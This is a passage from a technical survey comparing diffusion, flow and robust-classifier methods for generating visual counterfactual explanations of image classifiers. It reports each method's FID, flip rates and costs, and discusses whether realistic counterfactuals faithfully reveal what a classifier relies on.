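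This takes a lot of computation. When DiME starts at noise level 60, the inner runs take $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ steps for one image, and DiME may have to repeat the process with a larger weight on the classification loss. It worked on small CelebA portraits, where it changed the classifier's decision about smiling in 97% of cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, none of its images reached the target class for any of three pairs of similar animals, such as sorrel horses and zebras, according to results that *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces from an earlier comparison.

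DVCE (*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, 2022) uses the quick one-step estimate and combines the gradient of the classifier being explained with that of a second, robust classifier, whose gradients tend to point towards visible changes. If the robust gradient is within 30° of the explained classifier's gradient, DVCE follows the robust gradient unchanged. Otherwise, DVCE projects the robust gradient onto a cone around the explained classifier's gradient, which reduces the angle to 30°. A small step in the projected direction still raises the explained classifier's score at $\cos 30° \approx 87\%$ of the fastest possible rate.

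Following the robust gradient alone would be simpler, but the result would explain the robust model instead of the ordinary one. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), which applies cone projection to eye scans, notes that robust models are considerably less accurate than ordinary ones.

Cone projection doesn't fully avoid this problem. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested DVCE on a network with random weights, whose gradients are meaningless. The paper attributes the method's undesirable behaviour there to the robust classifier, which still supplied meaningful directions. This is plausible because, at an angle of 30°, the part of the step perpendicular to the explained classifier's gradient is half as long as the step itself. The denoiser probably removes meaningless noise more readily than a meaningful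 change, so what remains in the image may come largely from the robust classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* also found that the robust classifier influenced DVCE's results.

ACE, a later method by Jeanneret and colleagues, starts with an adversarial attack. At each step, it adds noise to the altered image, denoises it, classifies the result, and passes the gradient back through the whole denoising process. Faint adversarial noise gets lost in the added noise, so only changes that survive denoising can flip the decision, and these are usually visible. ACE then uses the difference between the original and altered images to choose a region, and edits only that region in a second pass.

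How often ACE succeeds depends heavily on the attack's distance penalty. On CelebA, the version with an L1 penalty flipped 98% of the decisions about smiling, and the version with a squared distance penalty flipped 84%. For sorrels and zebras, the L1 version flipped 47% and the squared distance version flipped 81%.

### LDCE's filter for gradients

LDCE runs the denoising loop on compressed codes. It encodes the photograph, adds noise to the code, and estimates the clean code at each step. The decoder turns this estimate into an image for the classifier, and the gradient passes back through the decoder to the code. Because the loop runs on compressed codes, the diffusion model can generate the broad content of the image while the decoder adds the fine detail.

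It also replaces DVCE's second classifier with the diffusion model itself. Many diffusion models can predict noise with or without a class label or text description. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_z \log p(t \mid z) = \nabla_z \log p(z \mid t) - \nabla_z \log p(z)$$

so the difference between the two predictions estimates which change to the code $z$ would make the target class $t$ more likely according to the diffusion model. At each position in the code, LDCE measures the angle between this direction and the one the classifier's gradient favours. If the angle exceeds a threshold, LDCE sets the gradient at that position to zero.

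On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the filter made LDCE's results more realistic, lowering the FID from 21.7 to 14.0, but fewer were valid, with the share of flipped decisions falling from 98% to 83%. Some of the lost flips were probably adversarial. But the filter also removes the classifier's gradient where the classifier relies on something that the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class, so others may have revealed real peculiarities of the classifier.

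The text-guided version needs no component trained on the classifier's own data, which is useful when that data is private. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* used it to study mistakes made by ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. For misclassified photographs of young bald eagles, the counterfactuals added the white head that the birds develop only as adults. The classifier also misclassified 88% of 50 newly collected photographs of young eagles. This tests the explanations better than another realism score would, because the new photographs confirmed an error that the counterfactuals had suggested.

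LDCE was also faster than the earlier methods. On the same graphics card, it produced four counterfactuals in 156 seconds. DVCE took 210 seconds to produce four, and ACE took 184 seconds to produce one.

### One-step estimates and masks

MaskDiME returns to pixel space. Guo and colleagues replaced DiME's inner denoising with the one-step estimate and added a mask that restricts where the image can change. For the smiling attribute, at every step they select the 5% of pixels with the largest classifier gradients and slightly enlarge the selected area. Outside this area, the noisy image is the original photograph with noise added. A second, smaller mask controls which changes enter the clean image that the classifier receives.

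Their tests on CelebA add these parts one at a time.

| Version | FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 97.2% |
| One-step estimate, no mask | 95.76 | 55.2% |
| Guidance eight times stronger, no mask | 15.94 | 100% |
| Stronger guidance, fixed mask | 4.21 | 99.7% |
| Stronger guidance, changing masks (MaskDiME) | 0.71 | 100% |

The method fails when it uses the one-step estimate alone. Stronger guidance makes it flip the classifier's decisions again but leaves visible artefacts. Adding the masks then lowers the FID far below DiME's.

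Guo and colleagues acknowledge that large unmodified regions can bias FID, so much of that last improvement may come from copied pixels. The gap is smaller on sFID, which compares the results with photographs of other people, where DiME scores 4.89 and MaskDiME scores 3.29. MaskDiME has a clearer advantage in speed, running more than 30 times as fast as DiME on the same 1,000 images.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also works in pixel space, but it keeps the noise at one intermediate level instead of lowering it step by step. This is because high noise allows large changes that are hard to confine, while low noise allows only small ones. At each of up to 15 updates, a network called Pixel Mean Flow predicts a clean image from the noisy one in a single step. FiRe classifies the prediction, adjusts the noisy image and predicts again, stopping as soon as the target score reaches 0.85.

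On high-resolution CelebA portraits, they tested how much noise this requires. Here 0 means no noise and 1 means pure noise.

| Noise level | FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.37 | 87.3% |
| 0.4 | 1.98 | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 8.14 | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 12.6 | 99.9% |

The search could not make the change in some faces when there was too little noise, and it altered more than necessary when there was too much. An average of 2.2 attributes changed at a noise level of 0.8, compared with 1.2 at 0.4.

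FiRe's masks differ from MaskDiME's because FiRe accumulates all its changes at the same noise level. Once a region enters the mask for the noisy image, it stays there, so later updates don't erase a half-finished smile. A softer mask blends the predicted image with the original photograph. Adding these masks lowered FID from 19.1 to 4.0, but sFID fell only from 30.2 to 24.3, which again suggests that copied pixels explain part of the gain in FID. Stopping early and adapting the guidance strength then reduced sFID to 17.9. Most of that reduction came from stopping early, which also seems to matter for plain latent descent.

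Zeng and colleagues also removed pacemakers from chest X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels. A classifier can use a pacemaker as a shortcut for a diagnosis, since patients with one are more likely to be ill. All the masked or accelerated methods flipped nearly every decision, but FiRe had the lowest FID, 17.4 compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME.

C-VCE uses a mask in latent space and gives the classifier a much smaller role. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, the denoising network contains a layer that predicts named attributes, such as "smiling" or "young". A user changes one of these values, and the network denoises the code accordingly. The classifier's gradient determines only the mask. Outside the mask, C-VCE replaces the predicted noise with

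$$\frac{x_k - \sqrt{a_k}\,x}{\sqrt{1 - a_k}}$$

where $x$ is now the code of the original photograph. This is exactly the noise that, when removed, gives back the original code.

The paper compares C-VCE with a latent version of DVCE on CelebA. When adding smiles, C-VCE changed the pixels 31% less by L1 distance but flipped slightly fewer decisions (97.9% against 99.8%). The gap in flipped decisions was much larger for adding beards to women, who hardly ever have them in CelebA. Latent DVCE flipped 75% of these decisions by pasting on facial hair. C-VCE flipped only 1.3% and mostly left the faces unchanged, because the network had learned that women rarely have beards. The paper counts this as faithfulness to the data, but it also means that the diffusion model can prevent a user from finding out how the classifier would treat a bearded woman.

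### When the classifier and the generator disagree

*CLEAR* addresses such disagreements directly. Its flow-matching model predicts a velocity $v$, the direction in which a noisy code should move to become realistic. The classifier's gradient gives a second direction, $u$, that raises the target score. If the two point partly in opposite directions, CLEAR splits $u$ into a part parallel to $v$ and a part perpendicular to it. It keeps the perpendicular part and multiplies the opposing part by $1 - \beta$, where

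$$\beta = \min\left(1,\ \frac{-\cos(u, v)}{0.5}\right)$$

CLEAR keeps about 65% of the opposing part when the two directions are 100° apart and removes all of it at 120° or more.

In tests on smiling, adding the classifier's direction unchanged gave an FID of 4.47. Removing every opposing part gave an FID of 3.66 but reduced the flip rate to 95.6%. CLEAR's compromise gave an FID of 2.18 and a flip rate of 99.6%.

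The size of this improvement is puzzling because CLEAR typically changes $u$ very little. Across its five tasks, it kept 83% to 89% of the opposing part on average, which corresponds to typical angles only a few degrees past 90°. The opposing part is small at such angles, so removing a sixth of it changes $u$ by about 1%. The benefit probably comes from a smaller number of strong conflicts that don't show up in the averages.

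Because CLEAR works in latent space, it encodes and decodes each photograph with a VAE, which slightly changes the background. CLEAR therefore pastes the original pixels back outside the mask. Without this step, the FID rose to 3.52.

### Flows that do not follow the classifier's gradient

A flow can also serve as a realism score. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) presents PLACE, which still searches latent space by gradient but adds a term rewarding codes that a normalizing flow gives a high density for the target class. On MNIST, this raised the density. On CelebA, the flow gave REVISE's results a higher density than PLACE's, although REVISE's images were much less realistic by FID (443 against 124). A high density in latent space evidently doesn't guarantee a realistic image, so using a learned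 model of the data only as a score is not enough to ensure realism.

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, uses the flow to make the change and needs only the classifier's labels. It trains a flow between random noise and the codes of a VAE or GAN, and gives the flow the label that the classifier assigns to each image. Because the label already provides the class, the noise only has to preserve everything else, such as the handwriting style of a digit. To change a 4 into a 9, LeapFactual runs the flow backwards with the label "4", which removes information about the class, and then forwards with the label "9". It repeats this in small steps, which mix the two classes gradually, until the classifier changes its answer.

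On a version of MNIST, LeapFactual reached the target class 98.7% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search in the same VAE. It also had less effect on properties such as slant and stroke thickness. Because it doesn't need a gradient, it could in principle explain the decisions of human annotators. Cao and colleagues tested this on 1024 by 1024 pixel images of faces, using the image-text model CLIP in place of a person judging whether someone is smiling. Five steps changed 71% of the judgements and 20 steps changed 99%.

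They also offer a version that continues past the classifier's boundary, so the image shows the target class more clearly. To test it, they trained a classifier on a fifth of a dataset of galaxy photographs, generated counterfactuals, and added them to the training data, labeled with their target classes.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the real images | 81.1% |
| The same, plus ordinary counterfactuals | 79.7% |
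| The same, plus counterfactuals past the boundary | 82.4% |
| All the real images | 85.3% |

The ordinary counterfactuals made the classifier worse, presumably because many of them had crossed only the weak classifier's boundary and didn't show the target class. Those that went further past the boundary helped a little. Going past the boundary is therefore better for improving a classifier, but an image right at the boundary shows more precisely where that classifier changes its decision.

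CounterFlow comes closest to removing latent space. Sevellec and colleagues train a flow that starts from the photograph instead of from noise and moves its pixels directly to a counterfactual. They pair each training image with the most similar image in a batch of 256 from the target class, using the codes of a VAE to measure similarity. If $x_0$ is the original and $x_1$ its partner, the flow learns to move the blend $(1-s)x_0 + s x_1$ with velocity $x_1 - x_0$, for every $s$ between 0 and 1. A second loss rewards movement that raises the classifier's target score. After training, the method produces a counterfactual by following the learned velocity for 40 steps, without the VAE or the classifier's gradient.

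On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, all of CounterFlow's results reached the target class, with an FID of 62.5 against real images of that class. Khorram and Li's latent method reached the target class 99% of the time, with an FID of 115. FastDiME, an accelerated version of DiME, reached it only 16% of the time. Pairing CounterFlow's training images at random instead of with the VAE raised the FID only to 63.3, so the VAE seems to matter little for realism. It mainly helped keep the results closer to the originals.

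Sevellec and colleagues call CounterFlow's realism state of the art in their abstract but competitive in their conclusion, and the evidence fits "competitive" better. They tested it only on images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller and compared it with two other methods on each dataset. For MNIST, they computed FID from the features of the classifier being explained, so the measure isn't independent of that classifier. The pairing also allows one target image to be matched with many originals, which could lead the flow to favour typical examples of a class and ignore unusual ones.

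Still, CounterFlow shows that a model can learn realistic edits in raw pixel space, at least for small images. In most of the examples that Sevellec and colleagues show, the classifier switches to the target class early in the edit, and the rest of the edit makes the image look more like that class. A plain pixel search would have stopped at the switch, but the flow continues because it has learned where the real images are.

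### Pixels and latents compared

The methods combine the same few parts in different ways.

| Method | Where the edit happens | What keeps it realistic | Use of the classifier's gradient | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Noisy pixels | Diffusion model | Every step, on a fully denoised image | About 1,800 denoising steps per image |
| DVCE | Noisy pixels | Diffusion model and robust classifier | Every step, combined with the robust gradient | 210 s for four images |
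| ACE | Pixels | Denoising of the attacked image | Every attack step, through the denoising | 184 s for one image |
| LDCE | Noisy latent codes | Diffusion model and gradient filter | Every step, where it passes the filter | 156 s for four images |
| LeapFactual | Codes of a VAE or GAN | Generator and flow | None | Repeated decoding and classification; 250 repetitions for galaxies |
| MaskDiME | Noisy pixels in a mask | Diffusion model and copied pixels | Every step, on a one-step estimate | Over 30 times faster than DiME |
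| C-VCE | Noisy latent codes in a mask | Diffusion model with named attributes | Only to choose the mask | One pass of 200 steps |
| FiRe | Noisy pixels in a mask | One-step denoiser and copied pixels | Up to 15 updates | 6.4 minutes for 1,000 small portraits, after training |
| CLEAR | Noisy latent codes in a mask | Flow and copied pixels | 20 steps, with conflicts reduced | 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME |
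| CounterFlow | Pixels | Flow trained on pairs of real images | Only in training | 40 steps per image; new training for each classifier |

The compute figures come from different hardware and image sizes, so only the times for DVCE, ACE and LDCE are directly comparable. CounterFlow's FID on CIFAR-10 also can't be compared with FiRe's on portraits, and the papers don't all define sFID in the same way.

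The papers on MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR follow the same protocol on high-resolution CelebA, with the same classifier and data split. They also list scores for older methods.

| Method | Space | Smile: FID | Smile: sFID | Age: FID | Age: sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Pixels | 18.1 | 27.7 | 18.7 | 27.8 |
| ACE (L1) | Pixels | 3.21 | 20.2 | 5.31 | 21.7 |
| LDCE (text) | Latent | 13.6 | 25.8 | 14.2 | 25.6 |
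| MaskDiME | Pixels | 2.51 | 18.1 | 4.43 | 19.4 |
| FiRe | Pixels | 1.98 | 17.9 | 3.02 | 18.6 |
| CLEAR | Latent | 2.18 | 17.4 | 4.11 | 19.0 |

The choice of space doesn't predict the ranking. FiRe and CLEAR are almost level on smiling, and FiRe is slightly ahead on age. Methods within each space differ far more, as DiME and FiRe do. LDCE's sFID values are only approximately comparable with the rest. The top three methods come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Denmark, and all three restrict changes with masks, which helps their scores.

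On ImageNet, the pixel method from *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* had the lowest FID for changing a sorrel into a zebra, an edit that affects the whole animal. It scored 8.0, compared with 24.3 for CLEAR, 32.5 for MaskDiME and 84.2 for LDCE guided by class labels. It also had the lowest FID on the other two pairs of animals, though CLEAR was much closer there. However, Guo and colleagues found that it needed about ten times as much memory as MaskDiME on faces.

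The remaining reasons to prefer one space are mostly practical. Latent codes are smaller than images, and CLEAR could use generators that other researchers had already trained. For FiRe, Zeng and colleagues had to train a new model for each dataset, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four graphics cards. However, pixel methods such as FiRe avoid encoding and decoding errors, which CLEAR can repair only outside the edited region. Both methods reportedly run two to three times as fast as MaskDiME, but at different resolutions, so it is unclear which would be faster on the same portraits.

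## Can pixel-space search work if the classifier itself is robust?

Latent search and diffusion methods work with an existing classifier and use a second model to keep the image realistic. Another option is to train the classifier so that its gradient points towards realistic changes. A plain pixel search may then be enough. DVCE and the method of Zaher and colleagues use a robust network as a helper, whereas here the robust network is the classifier being explained.

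### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the worst version of each training image within a distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

At each training step, the program attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and then updates the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. This makes training much slower.

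In the earlier example with data on the line $x_2 = 0$, the classifier $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$ gives the point $(1, 0)$ a score of 1. An attacker who can move the point by 0.5 can lower the score by up to $0.5\sqrt{101} \approx 5$, which flips the decision. If the weight on $x_2$ were 0, the same attacker could lower the score by only 0.5. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the weight on $x_2$, which ordinary training left unchanged. With that weight at 0, the shortest change from $(-1, 0)$ to a score of 1 follows the data line to $(1, 0)$.

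### Gradients that people can read

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. When they plotted the gradient of the loss for each pixel, it looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks it followed edges and other visible features of the object. Researchers now call these perceptually aligned gradients. When Tsipras and colleagues changed images far enough along these gradients, the images often came to look like another class. On a simplified version of ImageNet, they allowed changes 40 times as large as those used in training.

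Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to generate and edit images. For example, they trained a robust classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, then turned images of one into the other by raising the classifier's score for the target class. Some edits failed because the classifier, trained against a different kind of perturbation, relied on the background instead of the animal. A failed edit like this would still be useful as an explanation, because it shows the user what the classifier relies on.

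The images they generated from scratch were less realistic than those of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, with an FID of 36.0 against 7.4 on ImageNet.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether people see the target class too. They changed photographs towards one of eight other categories, such as "dog" or "crab", and showed each result for a fifth of a second. When a robust network guided the changes, people chose the target category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network did not shift people's choices towards the target. The changes had a Euclidean length of at most 30 over 150,528 pixel values, or about 20 of 256 brightness levels per value if spread evenly.

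Such edits can also help people learn. *L-WISE* (2024) reports that novices learned unfamiliar image categories better when a robust network had enhanced the training images. But it also selected easier images first, so the edits may account for only part of the gain.

### Off-manifold robustness and gradient alignment

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on the data manifold. They compare how much a classifier's output changes under random noise $u$ with how much it changes under $u_{\text{off}}$, the part of that noise perpendicular to the manifold. A classifier is off-manifold robust to degree $\rho$ if

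$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho$$

A small $\rho$ means that little of the classifier's sensitivity comes from off-manifold directions. It doesn't mean that the classifier is insensitive overall.

Their other definition concerns the gradient. Let $\nabla_{\text{on}} f(x)$ be the part of the gradient along the manifold. The gradient is on-manifold aligned to degree $\rho$ if

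$$\frac{\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla_{\text{on}} f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert^2} \le \rho$$

This ratio is the off-manifold share of the squared gradient, which was 99% in the line example.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two properties are equivalent, with the same $\rho$, for normally distributed noise whose standard deviation $\sigma$ approaches zero. This is because small noise $u$ changes the output by about $\nabla f(x)^\top u$, whose average square is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$. For the off-manifold part of the noise, the average square is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x) - \nabla_{\text{on}} f(x)\rVert^2$. Dividing the second average by the first cancels $\sigma^2$ and gives the ratio in the second definition.

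So the theorem connects two descriptions of one property, but doesn't explain why robust training produces it. Adversarial training resists changes in every direction, without knowing where the manifold is. Srinivas and colleagues' main argument uses a simpler form of robust training, which penalises large gradients:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\lVert\nabla_{\text{on}} f(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\rVert^2$$

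The classifier needs some on-manifold gradient to tell the classes apart, so reducing that part eventually raises the classification loss. Reducing the off-manifold part does not raise the loss, because the training images all lie on the manifold. Training should therefore remove the off-manifold part first. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is not a rigorous proof for real networks.

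The theorem also covers only the gradient at a real image. A counterfactual search takes many steps away from that image, and only experiments can show whether the gradient stays useful along the way.

### The data manifold and the signal manifold

A gradient can lie along the data manifold and still point in a direction that is irrelevant to the label. Changing the wall behind a person from white to grey produces another realistic portrait but shouldn't affect a hair classifier. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of it. The signal manifold contains only the variation in the signal.

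They prove that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier, which returns the true probability of each class, lie on the signal manifold, because its output does not depend on the distractor. They hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on this manifold.

"Signal" here means anything that carries statistical information about the label. In CelebA, make-up can carry information about the label "blond", so a robust classifier could satisfy the theory and still produce a counterfactual that adds lipstick. Some datasets have no distractor. In ordinary MNIST the background is always black, and in datasets with many varied classes the background often helps to identify the class.

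### Too little robustness and too much

To test their explanation, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, increasing the strength of each. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder and measured how the output responded to noise along those directions and perpendicular to them.

They measured alignment by comparing each classifier's gradient with the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$, which is the direction that makes an image more likely as an example of class $y$. They estimated the score from a diffusion model's denoiser $D$ as $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$ and used LPIPS to measure how similar the gradient and the score look. They found three regimes.

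| Regime | Sensitivity to noise | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Still high off the manifold | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low off the manifold, largely unchanged along it | High | Most similar to the score |
| Excessive robustness | Low in both directions | Falls steeply | Less similar again |

Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than to equally large noise along it, a difference that Stutz and colleagues' angle measurements couldn't show.

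Alignment also rose with robustness on ImageNet and on a version reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. It eventually fell on the reduced version, the only one of the two tested with excessively robust networks.

The score is an imperfect standard because it contains everything that makes an image likely, including the background. A gradient's similarity to the score therefore can't show whether the gradient lies on the signal manifold or only on the data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues tested this distinction separately by adding a letter A to MNIST digits as a distractor. Both the ordinary and the robust network were less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, but the difference was much larger for the robust network.

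### Counterfactuals made directly in pixels

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, used robust classifiers to make counterfactuals without a generator. They fixed how far the image could move and searched for the highest target score within that distance. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, kept this approach but changed the distance. They solve

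$$\max_{x'}\ \log f_t(x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big(\sum_i |x'_i - x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$$

with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Euclidean distance, with $p=2$, spread changes over the whole ImageNet photograph, including the background. The L1 distance, with $p=1$, changed a few pixels to extreme colours. Boreiko and colleagues chose $p = 1.5$ with $\varepsilon = 50$.

In their formula for the best step, the change to pixel value $i$ is proportional to $|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$, where $w_i$ is the gradient for that value, until the value reaches the limit of its range. A value with ten times the gradient of another changes ten times as much when $p = 2$ and a hundred times as much when $p = 1.5$. As $p$ approaches 1, almost all the change goes to the values with the largest gradients.

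They tested the distances on a ResNet-50 trained to resist several kinds of perturbation. Eighteen machine-learning researchers then judged counterfactuals for 94 images.

| Distance | FID, ordinary photographs | FID, unusual photographs | Judged realistic | Shows meaningful features of the class | Subtle but understandable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | 9.6 | 35.7 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
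| $p=1.5$ | 6.9 | 22.6 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| $p=2$ | 7.9 | 23.1 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The unusual photographs lie outside the normal ImageNet data, so a method can't get a good FID by leaving them unchanged. The ℓ1.5 distance did best on both sets, though its lead over Euclidean distance was small.

The counterfactuals were better at showing class features than at looking real. Even with the best distance, the judges considered fewer than two in five of them realistic. This fits Ilanchezian and colleagues' later study, in which ophthalmologists easily spotted the images from a robust pixel method.

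Boreiko and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to be robust to Euclidean perturbations of different sizes. A size of 0.1 was too small to give good counterfactuals, sizes from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar results, and 1.0 produced more artefacts. This agrees with Srinivas and colleagues' finding that an intermediate amount of robustness works best.

### Editing at several scales

Robust training isn't the only way to make pixel search produce visible changes. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, leave the network alone and change how the search represents the image. They write it as a sum of components at resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels:

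$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r R_r P_r\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is a small image of $r$ by $r$ pixels, $R_r$ enlarges it to full size, and $\tanh$ keeps the pixel values within range. The search adjusts all the components at once.

Ignoring $\tanh$, a gradient step changes the image by $\eta\sum_r R_r R_r^\top \nabla f$, which has the same form as the $JJ^\top$ step in latent search. Suppose each number in the 8 by 8 component controls a block of 28 by 28 pixels. If all 784 pixels in the block have the same gradient, their contributions add up, so the block changes 784 times as much as it would through the finest component. If the gradient alternates in sign from pixel to pixel, the contributions cancel. Broad changes therefore grow much faster than fine noise.

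The finest component can still produce any pixel pattern, so the search also shifts the image randomly and adds noise at every step. Fort and Whitaker found that they needed both these disturbances and the multiple resolutions to produce recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP models without a generator. The search took 100 steps. The method could also add snow to a photograph of a road or put a volcano in the background.

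These results are promising for counterfactuals, but Fort and Whitaker didn't test the images as explanations. They searched for images that matched text descriptions, usually with three CLIP models at once, instead of trying to change a classifier's decision, and they report no flip rates or distances from the original. Image quality varied between runs, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Smoothness is also a much weaker constraint than realism, since the sum of resolutions doesn't specify what a face looks like.

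The idea grew out of work on robustness. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a classifier several resolutions of each image at once and found that attacks on it became easier for people to interpret. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) later used Fort and Whitaker's method to visualise a model's internal representations, because plain pixel search tends to find patterns that exploit one particular model.

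In a related approach, *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) searches over an image's Fourier spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves, and divides each wave's strength by its frequency raised to a power $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, a plain gradient step changes a wave of ten times the frequency only a hundredth as much, because the division scales both the gradient and the resulting change to the image. The paper uses this method to visualise a class hidden inside a compromised classifier, so the method's value for counterfactuals is also untested.

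Other methods are designed to produce counterfactuals without a trained generator. *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (2021) combines general assumptions about images with constraints that keep the result near the data. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) finds the regions that cause the classifier to assign similar images to the target class, then copies some of their pixels into the original. Both methods can explain an ordinary classifier, unlike the approach that requires a robust one.

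### Explaining a different classifier

A robust classifier's counterfactuals don't explain the ordinary classifier that, for example, a hospital may be using. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore reject direct attacks as a general method.

Tsipras and colleagues' theoretical example shows how different robust and ordinary classifiers can be. One feature gives the correct label 95% of the time. Thousands of others are each only weakly informative, but their average gives the correct label more than 99% of the time. An ordinary classifier uses the average, which an attacker can reverse by shifting every weak feature slightly. A robust classifier therefore relies on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%. In this example, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A counterfactual from the robust classifier would change the strong feature and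 reveal nothing about the weak ones that the ordinary classifier uses.

Real classifiers can still share important faults. When Boreiko and colleagues used a robust classifier to change photographs towards "Granny Smith", an apple variety, text-like marks kept appearing. They checked the training images and found that 90 of 1,300 had watermarks, 53 of them from the same photo agency. When they added that agency's watermark to test images, the share of "Granny Smith" predictions that were correct fell from 61% to 44% for the robust classifier and from 90% to 53% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They first suspected the fault from images made with the robust classifier, but had to test the ordinary one separately to confirm that it had the same fault.

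The more direct reply to the objection is to deploy the robust classifier. Where people are entitled to an explanation, somewhat lower accuracy may be acceptable if they can understand the model's counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Training* generates counterfactuals at every training iteration and feeds them back to the model so that it learns to give plausible ones.

Making a classifier robust can greatly reduce its accuracy. Boreiko and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 classified 57.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 76.0% for the ordinary version. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture, and 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. The gap varied widely, and one robust model slightly outperformed its ordinary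 counterpart. However, these models are judged on resistance to attack, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy must be lost to get readable counterfactuals. The results on intermediate robustness suggest that the loss could be smaller.

People also won't necessarily agree with a robust classifier's counterfactuals. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched BigGAN's latent space for images that two robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for each image they were assigned.

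The four classifiers used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time, but the design guarantees that average because exactly one classifier in each pair can agree with the person. The results for 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images are more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose unusually difficult images, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller. But a counterfactual search also looks for images that raise a classifier's score, so it can end at an image that a robust classifier confidently assigns to the target class but most people don't.

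## Does a realistic counterfactual show what the classifier relies on?

A realistic counterfactual can hide a classifier's faults. In the earlier example, real data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$. The classifier $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$ is easy to fool because it is very sensitive to movement off the line, while $f(x) = x_1$ doesn't have this fault. With the nearly perfect generator from before, a latent search ends at about $(0.98, 0.002)$ for the faulty classifier and at $(1, 0)$ for the sound one. From these results alone, the classifiers would seem practically the same. An unrestricted search makes the fault obvious because it ends at about $(-0.98, 0.198)$ for the faulty classifier and still ends at $(1, 0)$ for the sound one.

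Chowdhury and colleagues raise this objection against generators in general. They argue that counterfactuals made with an outside generator don't correspond to the classifier's decision boundaries. If they are right, the generator can make the explanation of a flawed classifier look sensible.

### Three sevens from one classifier

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues trained a simple network on MNIST to over 90% accuracy, then used three methods to turn one handwritten 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original. Schut and colleagues' method, which looks for images the classifier is confident about, returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches a latent space, returned a much more convincing 7.

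The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7. Checking its decision therefore can't settle which image explains it best. Altmeyer and colleagues propose comparing counterfactuals with what the classifier has learned about the target class $t$, and define two properties in parallel:

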